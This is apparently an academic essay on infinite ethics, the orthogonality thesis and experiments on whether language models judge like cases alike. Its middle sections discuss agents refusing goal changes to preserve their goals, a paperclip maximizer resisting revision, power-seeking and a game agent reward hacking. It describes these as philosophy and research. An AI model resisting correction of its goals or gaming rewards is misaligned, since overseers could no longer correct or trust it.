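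Another option is to declare one frame correct, and a natural candidate is the frame in which the radiation left over from the Big Bang looks the same in every direction. This is consistent, and it lets value be objective. But nothing in the laws of physics makes this frame special, and it's hard to see why a child's well-being should depend on how the child's planet moves relative to that radiation. Anyone who rejected favouring particular times as arbitrary will probably reject favouring a particular frame too.

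Without a special frame, discounters have to give up another of their usual beliefs, that place doesn't matter. Suppose all observers give an event the same weight, and each gives equal weight to events in different places that are simultaneous for that observer. Then A and B must have equal weight, because they are simultaneous for someone travelling at a quarter of the speed of light. Now take two events on Ann's planet, a century apart. Some distant third event is simultaneous with the earlier one for one traveller and with the later one for another. All three must then have equal weight, so there is no discounting.

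This is a problem for Lloyd's explanation of why nearness in time matters. Lloyd appeals to the overlap between two people's future light cones, the regions of spacetime that each can still affect. All observers agree about where these regions are. But Lloyd also argues that a rescuer's region overlaps equally with those of any two people who are in danger at the same time, wherever they are. If this holds for every observer's definition of "the same time", then all the overlaps are equal and provide no basis for discounting.

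### Discounting by the spacetime interval

If place is allowed to matter, discounters can use the interval between two events. Observers disagree about the time t and the distance x between the events, but they agree about t² − x². When this is positive, the interval is its square root, which is the time a clock would record if it travelled between them at a constant speed. From the moment of Ann's choice, the interval to A is √(4² − 0²) = 4 years, and the interval to B is √(5² − 4²) = 3 years. Ben measures different times and distances but gets the same two intervals. If both discount by the interval, they agree that B is better.

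The interval doesn't depend on how fast the judge is moving, but it does depend on where the judge is. Suppose Carl lives on the distant planet and chooses at the same time as Ann, by the clocks of the two planets. For him, the interval is √(4² − 4²) = 0 to A and 5 years to B, so he prefers A, and each of them puts the other's planet first.

Ann may also change her mind. If A is 10% larger than B, she prefers A at first, because A is worth 1.1 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.90 and B is worth 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. A year later, the interval to A is 3 years and the interval to B is 0. B is now worth its full value of 1, while A is worth 1.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.94, so she prefers B. Discounting at a constant rate is supposed to prevent this kind of reversal, but it doesn't when the discount depends on the interval instead of time.

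The most serious problem comes from events near the edge of Ann's future light cone, which only a signal at almost the speed of light could reach. The interval between Ann and these events is close to zero, however far away they are. A child born 100 light-years away, just as a light signal from Ann arrives, would therefore count as much as a child born next door today, while a child born next door in a century would count for about 0.6% as much.

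If infinitely many happy planets are spread evenly through space, these distant children outweigh everyone else. On a planet 100 light-years away, the events within an interval of one year are those of the first 1.8 days after the signal arrives. This window is inversely proportional to the planet's distance, but the number of planets at roughly that distance grows with its square. The total weight of these events therefore grows without limit as more distant planets are included, however high the discount rate. Ann would have to care almost entirely about the most distant places she could affect.

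### One more happy person

Infinite worlds also create a problem for people who don't discount. Imagine a person at every integer, each with a welfare of 1 if happy and 0 if not.

- In world X, everyone from 1 upwards is happy: 1, 2, 3, …
- In world Y, everyone from 0 upwards is happy: 0, 1, 2, 3, …

Y is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so by the Pareto principle it is better than X. But we can turn Y into X by giving each person the welfare of the neighbour one place below. This only changes who gets what, so by anonymity the two worlds are equally good. We therefore can't keep both principles in full.

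This can't happen with finitely many people, because no rearrangement of a finite list adds a happy person. One response is therefore to require indifference only to rearrangements that move finitely many people. This weaker principle, finite anonymity, doesn't apply to X and Y, since the shift moves everyone.

Finite anonymity and the Pareto principle are compatible, but requiring both can make a ranking discontinuous. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, trace this problem to Peter Diamond's 1965 study of infinite sequences of generations. Diamond proved that if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both principles is continuous. Any such ranking must sometimes reverse a strict preference because of arbitrarily small changes in people's welfare.

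In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that we can't represent such a ranking by giving each world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds, even if there are only two levels of welfare. To see why, suppose some function W assigns such numbers. Number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each of them a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the world in which exactly the people with fractions below r are happy. Let z(r) be the same world with one extra happy person.

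1. By the Pareto principle, W(z(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between them.
2. Take any s greater than r. Infinitely many people are happy in x(s) but not in x(r). If the extra person in z(r) isn't one of them, swap that person's welfare with that of someone who is. By finite anonymity, this doesn't change the value of z(r). Now x(s) is better for some people and worse for nobody, so W(x(s)) is greater than W(z(r)).
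3. So the gaps for different values of r never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as there are values of r. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so W can't exist.

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, adapt this proof to a much weaker Pareto principle. The principle applies only if nobody loses and, as we count along the line of people, the share of those counted so far who gain repeatedly gets close to 100%. No such function exists even under this weaker principle.

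### A ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking can be easy to describe even if no function can represent it by assigning a real number to each option. For example, pairs of real numbers can be ordered the way a dictionary orders words, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete and transitive rankings satisfying finite anonymity and the Pareto principle exist. But his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that they can pick one item from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking.

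Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that this reliance was unavoidable, and William Zame and Luc Lauwers later confirmed it. Zame showed that any such ranking can be used to construct a set so irregular that it has no well-defined size. Mathematicians can't prove that such sets exist without some form of the axiom of choice. So an agent could hardly use one of these rankings to guide its actions, since no explicit rule determines in every case which of two worlds it should prefer.

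In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) disprove Zame's further claim that a strict preference that treats generations equally must leave almost all pairs of worlds without a strict ranking. They group together worlds that differ only by a rearrangement of finitely many people, and rank the groups by the Pareto principle wherever it applies. They then use the axiom of choice to extend this ranking to a complete order without adding ties, so each world ties only with its own finite rearrangements. If we picked two worlds by tossing a coin for each person's welfare, the probability of a tie would be zero.

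Zame had shown that the set of pairs in which the first world is better contains no measurable part of positive size, and neither does the set in which the second is better. He concluded that the two sets combined contain no such part either, but combining two non-measurable sets can produce one. The mistake doesn't affect his other theorems. So a ranking can be fair to all generations and almost completely decisive, but we still can't write it down.

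### Keeping Pareto and giving up some comparisons

Finite anonymity may be too weak to count as full impartiality. One rule that satisfies it adds up welfare person by person and ranks a world at least as high as another if its running total eventually stays at least as high. Suppose only the odd-numbered people are happy in one world, and only the even-numbered people are happy in another. Starting from person 1, the totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, …, so the rule ranks the first world higher, but only because the count starts with an odd-numbered person.

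In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) instead require a ranking to stay the same whenever we rearrange the people in *both* worlds in the same way. This is the sense of invariance we applied to Ann's preferences between tea and coffee. It rules out adding from person 1, because swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one reverses the ranking.

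Permutation invariance is consistent with the Pareto principle's ranking of X and Y. A strict preference between a history and its swapped version led to a contradiction because swapping Ann and Ben twice puts them back where they started. Repeating the shift from Y to X never returns anyone to their starting place, so the same contradiction doesn't arise. Applying the shift to both worlds turns "Y is better than X" into "X is better than X without person 1", which is also true.

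The cost is that some worlds are incomparable. Goodman and Lederman credit Amanda Askell with the proof, which we can apply to the odd and even worlds:

1. Swapping odd-numbered and even-numbered people turns each world into the other, so neither can be better.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Make one happy person in the even world unhappy. By the Pareto principle, the result is worse than the original even world, so it is also worse than the odd world.
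3. Infinitely many happy people remain in the reduced even world, so we can pair them off with all the odd-numbered people. Swapping each pair turns the two worlds into each other, so the reduced even world must also be better than the odd world, which is a contradiction.

So neither world is better than the other, and they are not equally good. An agent who is impartial in this sense and wants everyone to be happy has to accept gaps in her preferences.

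Goodman and Lederman work out how small the gaps in the ranking can be. Their rule subtracts each person's welfare in the second world from their welfare in the first, then adds up the differences. If the total is positive and the same in any order of addition, the first world is better. For Y and X the total is 1, so Y is better. For the odd and even worlds the total depends on the order, so we can't compare them. With two levels of welfare, no ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and permutation invariance makes any comparison that this rule doesn't.

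With more levels of welfare, the argument requires another premise, which resembles the independence condition of expected utility theory but mixes worlds instead of lotteries. Egalitarians will object, because this premise rules out giving extra weight to equality. The rule also leaves surprising gaps. Suppose even-numbered people have welfare 2 and the rest have 0 in one world, while odd-numbered people have welfare 1 and the rest have 0 in the other. The first world looks better, but the rule can't compare them. The result covers only worlds with finitely many levels of welfare each, and Goodman and Lederman show that a more decisive ranking is possible without this limit.

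### Keeping anonymity and giving up some of Pareto

The other option is to keep full anonymity and accept that X and Y are equally good. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) constructs an explicit function whose value stays the same under every rearrangement, including infinite ones. The function guarantees a higher value only if nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain.

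When the possible levels of welfare are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the function works a little like giving priority to the worst off. It first compares how many people are at level 1 in each world, and the world with fewer is better. If the numbers are equal and finite, it compares level 2, and so on. If it reaches a level where both worlds have infinitely many people, it stops and ranks the worlds as equally good.

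This value can stay the same despite enormous gains. If everyone is at level 1 and we raise all the odd-numbered people to level 1,000, infinitely many people are still at level 1, so the value doesn't change. Anyone who wants people to prosper will find this hard to accept.

Dubey and Laguzzi also prove when a function with these Pareto guarantees can exist, even if it has to satisfy only finite anonymity. It exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers (…, −1, 0, 1, …), with no lowest or highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition because every set of them has a lowest member. If welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, no such function exists, and any complete ranking with these properties again depends on the axiom of choice.

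### Using positions in space and time

We could compare more worlds by considering where people are. In the case where even-numbered people have 2 and odd-numbered people have 1, any long enough stretch of the line contains more welfare in the first world. Wilkinson starts from a theory that extends this idea to space and time. We choose a starting point, add up the value in larger and larger regions around it, and prefer the world whose total eventually stays ahead. The theory requires every starting point to give the same answer. It is less impartial, because moving infinitely many people can now change the ranking.

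But the shape of the regions depends on the observer's frame. In Wilkinson's example, the inhabitants of a planet called Erid will live happy lives for ever, and a passing spacecraft may set their planet moving very slightly. The motion would make nobody better or worse off. Yet the undisturbed world counts as better if we draw the regions as circles in the undisturbed planet's frame, and the moving world counts as better if we draw them as circles in the moving planet's frame.

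Defining the regions by the spacetime interval makes all observers agree, but it brings back the problem with discounting, because each region extends forever along the light cone and can contain infinite value. Wilkinson solves this by measuring from points in the agent's past, so that each region overlaps only a finite part of the future that the agent can affect. One world is better than another if some such starting point puts it permanently ahead and none puts it permanently behind. By this rule, the two versions of Erid are equally good. Wilkinson expects a similar method to work in most realistic curved spacetimes.

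A discounter could borrow part of this solution. If Ann measured the interval from a fixed event in her past rather than from the moment of her choice, the weights of everything she could affect would add up to a finite total, at least in flat spacetime with evenly spread planets. But she would have to pick one event, and different events would give different rankings. Wilkinson avoids this choice by consulting all the starting points and checking whether they disagree.

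## Whether an intelligent agent would give up a partial goal

Wilkinson's rule for comparing infinite worlds assumes that happy lives are worth having, which none of the symmetries establishes. When we imposed symmetry between persons and between days on Ann's weighted sum of well-being, the one remaining weight could still be positive or negative, so she could want everyone to be happy or everyone, including herself, to be miserable.

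The weight can also be zero. Well-being then doesn't matter to her, and she can rank histories by something else, such as the number of paperclips in them. Swapping her life with Ben's doesn't change that number, so she is indifferent to the swap, as symmetry requires.

| Goal | Weight on own well-being | Weight on others' well-being | Survives the swap? | Satisfies the Pareto principle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
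| Everyone's happiness | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone's misery | −1 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Own happiness and others' misery | 1 | −1 | No | No |

A malicious but impartial Ann also judges like cases alike. She thinks that everyone ought to spread misery, and that Ben ought to torture her if that would produce more misery. Her goal doesn't depend on when things happen, so differences between reference frames in how events are dated don't affect it.

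The Pareto principle excludes both malice and the goal of making paperclips, but it isn't a symmetry. It assumes that a gain in someone's well-being makes an outcome better, which these agents deny. Hare's reply to the fanatic would persuade the malicious Ann only if imagining her victims' suffering made her share their desire to end it, which was the disputed step in his argument.

### A coherent Caligula

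The goal in the last row of the table fails the swap. Allan Gibbard suggested a similar goal in a reply to Korsgaard. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reports Gibbard's point that the Roman emperor Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible and still be thoroughly coherent. If Caligula counted his own suffering along with everyone else's, he would be like the malicious Ann. Suppose instead that he exempts himself, and that he reasons without error, has no false beliefs, and never regrets what he has done.

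Caligula can see that he and his victims are alike. He relies on the likeness when he works out what will hurt them by remembering what hurts him. To be moved by the likeness, he would have to accept a further claim, such as the principle that "because it's me" is never a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. Nothing else he believes commits him to that principle. Sidgwick's argument against the egoist doesn't apply to him either, because he has never said that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe.

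Even if Caligula accepted the principle, he might not become kind. He gives his own welfare a weight of 1 and other people's a weight of −1. He could make the weights equal by raising the second to 1, which would make him benevolent, or by lowering the first to −1, which would lead him to torture himself as well as others.

A critic could reply that the two weights aren't equally justified. Caligula dislikes his own pain because of how it feels, and his victims' pain feels the same way, but nothing about their pain explains why anyone should want it. This seems to me to describe most people's reasons correctly, but it depends on a claim about what pain gives us reason to want, and that claim isn't a symmetry.

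Smith would criticise Caligula differently, as a defective agent, because Smith thinks an ideal agent wants not to interfere with others. Caligula could accept this criticism and carry on, unless he also wanted to be a good example of an agent.

### What the orthogonality thesis leaves out

The example of Caligula shows at most that a terrible goal can be coherent. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with such a goal could also be extremely intelligent. Bostrom's examples include an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

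The thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, so it doesn't establish which goals are likely or easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against mistaking this modest claim for a stronger one about the AI we will probably get.

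Hume thought beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, no amount of knowledge could by itself give Caligula a new goal. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrides them, or could be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, since an agent might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. So the thesis leaves open whether a goal would survive full reflection.

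*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on evolutionary grounds against separating intelligence from values, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation. Evolution may well have shaped intelligence and values together in animals, but it also gave animals a strong preference for themselves and their young, so this history is poor evidence that intelligence leads to impartiality.

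### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the thesis. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. For the rest, he asks what someone would have to believe in order to deny that a highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal G. They would have to believe that:

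- a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and vast resources;
- no pattern of rewards could train one, and no environment could make one evolve;
- a wealthy society that itself badly wanted to achieve G couldn't pursue it effectively.

The last of these is especially hard to believe, because human societies have pursued all sorts of goals very effectively. Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart one particular individual, even after that individual is dead. This goal is about as partial as a goal can be, and vengeful people already come close to having it.

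Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines that people might build. Such machines might be unable to have large categories of goals, or they might all end up with one of a few goals. He finds the second much less plausible. Designers who suspected that their machine would drift away from the goal they gave it would do everything they could to stop it. The second possibility requires all of them to fail. And if machines don't keep the goals we give them, it isn't clear why they should drift towards the same few goals instead of many different ones.

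His most interesting argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. Suppose Caligula, with his ordinary human intelligence, owns one. He describes several policies, asks how much suffering each would cause, and chooses the one that would cause the most. Together, he and the Oracle make up a superintelligent agent with his goal. Anyone who thinks superintelligence always leads to good goals must say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that Caligula would change as he listened to it.

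He might change if he asked the Oracle about ethics, but he only asks it about suffering. The argument therefore shows that great intelligence can serve an unexamined goal. It depends on the premise that skill at planning can be separated from the goal it serves, which anyone who thinks real intelligence includes examining one's goals will reject.

### Why agents protect their goals

Suppose someone offers Caligula a pill that would make him kind. He expects to cause 1,000 hours of suffering if he refuses and 10 if he takes it. If he took it, he would be glad afterwards. But he has to decide now, and 1,000 hours is the better outcome by his present goal, so he refuses.

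Bostrom argues that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals. He lists three exceptions, besides the case of an agent that changes its goals to win others' trust. An agent may change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what those goals are. It may drop a goal that will hardly ever matter if the goal takes more resources to store than it is worth. Or it may have a goal about its goals, such as a wish to be the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.

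An argument from symmetry could persuade an agent of this last kind. If Ann wants to be fair as well as happy, an argument that her selfishness is unfair appeals to something she already wants. She may then take a pill that Caligula would refuse, to protect her goal of being fair.

Bostrom assumes that keeping a goal promotes it, but Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, shows that "promotes" is harder to define than it looks. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin imagines an academic, Artie, who will probably publish regularly and so has about a 91% chance of getting tenure. Publishing occasionally would give Artie a 75% chance, and publishing nothing would give almost none. If the baseline is the initial 91%, publishing occasionally counts against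 getting tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin concludes that, if promoting a goal means making it more likely, an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. He uses this against Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal have reason to acquire enormous resources. Acquiring enormous resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but acquiring enormous rather than moderate resources often doesn't, since someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly finds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

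We can extend Sharadin's point to goal preservation. Staying cruel rather than becoming kind clearly promotes Caligula's goal. But if Ann wants only to eat the last loaf today, keeping that desire until tomorrow does not promote her goal. The drawbacks of protecting a goal can also outweigh the benefits.

Sharadin also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Refusing the pill adds no suffering by itself, so on this account Caligula's refusal wouldn't promote his goal. But supporters of the account usually hold that an action also promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, so he again has a reason to refuse. Whether an agent has reason to protect its goals therefore depends on how far into the future those goals extend and what the realistic alternatives are.

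### Do complex goals lead to ethics?

Petersen thinks that superintelligent agents might become ethical by working out what their own goals mean. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program in full. Do staples count? Do clips count if they are 20 nanometres long, or if there is no paper left to clip?
2. So the agent must learn the details of its own final goal.
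3. It can't measure the goal against some further goal, because then the further goal would be the final one. It has to look for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. This coherence must extend over time. An agent whose later selves will undo its plans, like Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, is at war with itself.
5. Software is easy to copy, so there is no sharp line between an agent's later self and a separate successor with the same goal. Nor is there a sharp line between its earlier self and the people who gave it the goal.
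6. So the agent must make its goal cohere with what its designers wanted, which was presumably *useful* paperclips. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's, so it ends up reconciling everyone's goals, which is what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen considers a designer who wants to turn everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. He argues that her goals also have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine would consider their goals as well as hers.

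The early steps are plausible. An agent that has to fill in a vague goal may well need to ask what the people who set it had in mind. But two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. An agent also has a reason to want its successors to serve its goal, but that doesn't give it a reason to serve its predecessors' goals. Caligula's mother may have hoped he would be gentle, and he could know this without feeling any pressure to agree.

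The step from the designers to everyone else has a similar gap. Caligula has a conflict to resolve if he both wants and doesn't want Ben to suffer, but he and Ben can disagree about it without either being incoherent. Hare's argument about the driver and the cyclist faced a similar problem. Petersen needs the premise that an agent must reconcile other agents' goals with its own, not just know about them.

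Petersen acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is simple enough to specify completely, and he gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent agents will automatically be ethical. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he calls the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold" and accepts that an intelligent system could value any goal.

The later paper also discusses what it means to learn a final goal. In an example from Bostrom, a machine's goal is to realise the values somebody has described in a sealed letter. As the machine learns about the writer, it revises its beliefs about what those values are, but its goal stays the same. If Caligula wrote the letter, a machine that learned his values perfectly would become completely cruel.

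### Questioning one's own goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that an agent with *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, can have any goal. They deny that this holds for *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. A chess program only looks for good moves, but an adult playing a young child may let the child win, or leave the game because something more important has come up.

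Müller and Cannon criticise the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, which they think needs both kinds of intelligence at once. Imagine a machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These thoughts are already about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it shouldn't also realise that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to suppose it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

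They list four ways to resist this. One could say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they wouldn't bother, that they would never revise them, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so each answer needs an argument.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip maximizer needs a standard of "better". Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer of them.

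A paperclip maximizer would give up its goal if doing so produced enough paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine captures the maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer obeys because doing so results in more paperclips.

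Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon use "accessible" in two senses. The Go machine can consider any thought that we can, but whether it accepts the thought depends on whether the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false. The machine may agree that sparing people is better, without caring about it, if "better" means "causes less suffering".

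The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and find a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its goal would always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to make paperclips. By this reasoning, nobody could give up a final goal on reflection, because doing so would prove that it hadn't been their final goal. Häggström later admitted that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he was defending.

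Petersen gives the example of Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and good cheer more than money. We can say he always wanted happiness and has only found a better way to get it. But happiness is such a vague goal that deciding what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung offers two other explanations of why humans revise their goals and a machine might not. Perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or perhaps humans and machines are simply different. The first explanation seems doubtful to me, since it would make a parent's love for a child a means of satisfying such drives.

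Müller and Cannon are right that people can question their goals. But people usually have many goals, most of them vague, and can judge each one against the others. Ann might give up her selfishness because she also wants to be able to justify herself to Ben. A Caligula with one precise goal has no other goal to judge it against. So the disagreement is about whether an agent can judge its final goals by a standard that doesn't come from any of them.

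### If there are moral truths

Moral truths might provide such a standard. Suppose that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants, that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing an act is wrong is enough to move anyone not to do it. Then a superintelligent Caligula would discover that cruelty is wrong and would stop. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* puts the probability of moral realism, the claim that such moral truths exist, at about 85% and concedes that its argument fails without it.

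Both views have considerable support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism, the claim that moral judgments motivate, 41% did so, against 45% for the opposing view. Dung adds that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer may hold both views than these figures suggest.

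Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and Caligula may be neither. But Dung thinks the argument fails even if moral judgments always motivate. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't making a sincere moral judgment when she calls cruelty wrong. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong.

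This is a good reply to anyone who expects internalism to keep us safe, but it is less helpful to someone who thinks Caligula's goal would survive full reflection. If the strict view is true and there are moral truths, an unmoved Caligula hasn't really judged that cruelty is wrong, so there is a fact he doesn't know. His goal would be consistent, and his later selves might never reverse it, but it wouldn't be stable under full information. Someone who denies this must say that there are no moral facts, or that a person can know them and remain unmoved.

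Even if moral truths did motivate every intelligent agent, they might not make it impartial, because one such truth could be that parents ought to favour their own children. An impartial morality could also be terrible for Ann and Ben. Häggström discusses Bostrom's worry that, if only pleasure matters, an ideally moral machine would turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals and giving the machine the other hundred billion or so galaxies, a compromise that is still very slightly partial.

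Häggström, who credits the point to Armstrong, compares these positions by asking how many goals an agent could settle on if it kept revising them. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one if the Tall Order is right. The number could also lie in between. For example, reflection might rule out Caligula's exemption for himself but still allow an agent to settle on either impartial kindness or impartial malice.

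### Could intelligence require certain goals?

Dung thinks critics of the orthogonality thesis have argued against the wrong claim. The thesis allows that a superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at answering moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that language models already show a high degree of moral understanding, and argues that we shouldn't assume more advanced systems would lack it. But an agent can have the ability to understand what people ought to do without wanting to do it. To refute the thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire certain abilities.

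According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, agents that become highly intelligent will usually acquire moral sensitivity too, even if an intelligent agent as cruel as Caligula remains possible.

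Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. The same methods can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But a video game requires only a narrow range of skills, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the full range of real-world problems whatever reward it was trained on.

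Learning from other people might well require some concern for them, or at least a wish to get along with them. That would be a reason to doubt that an intelligent Caligula could exist, but not to doubt that an intelligent egoist with a few friends could. A child learns to talk and reason mostly from the handful of people who raise it, and it doesn't have to care about strangers as much as it cares about the people who raise it.

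## Whether language models treat like cases alike

Caligula and the paperclip maximizer are imaginary, but researchers can experiment on language models. These programs learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them further to answer questions. Many people already ask them who was in the wrong in a quarrel.

### Turning invariance into a test

To test a model for invariance, researchers give it a case and record its verdict, then change something that shouldn't matter and ask again. If 15 of 100 verdicts change, the flip rate is 15%. Models generate text partly at random, so a model may give different verdicts on the same case even when nothing has changed. Only flips beyond that baseline rate are evidence that the model isn't invariant.

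Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that testing whether a model treats like cases alike doesn't require knowing which verdict is right. This makes the test very useful in ethics. But they add that passing isn't enough, because a model that gave the same generic answer to every case would also pass. The tester also has to decide which features of a case are relevant, because the principle of universalizability doesn't specify them.

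Some changes to a case should change the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, give the example of someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. They gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then varied them by spelling out the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey, people's answers shifted by about 12 points when the stranger became family. Anyone who thinks parents may favour their children will find the family shift sensible, while a strict impartialist will count it as a failure.

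Kilov and colleagues wrote 1,000 short moral cases and added irrelevant material to them, such as unrelated stories, trivial details or old chat logs. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then listed the morally relevant features of each case. The additions often changed the length of the lists but did not change their meaning much. Lists for the same case with and without the additions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for similarity, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. This is good evidence that the models can ignore irrelevant material when they identify morally relevant features. It doesn't show that they reach the same verdict each time, because a model could identify the same features and weigh them differently.

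### The same quarrel, retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested models' verdicts using 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed. All four were released by spring 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

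A different model rewrote the posts. In the surface edits, it removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant detail. These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models changed when they reread the same post.

Retelling the story flipped an average of 24.3% of verdicts across two kinds of rewrite. Putting the story in the third person, with "the main person" in place of "I", flipped 27.3%. Keeping the "I" but removing the forum's slang flipped 21.3%.

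The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked the question. They asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, or moved their instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions. They also gave the models a post with no instructions.

| Model | Disagrees with itself | Surface edits | Retelling | Explanation first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
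|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Without instructions, the models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to give a verdict first.

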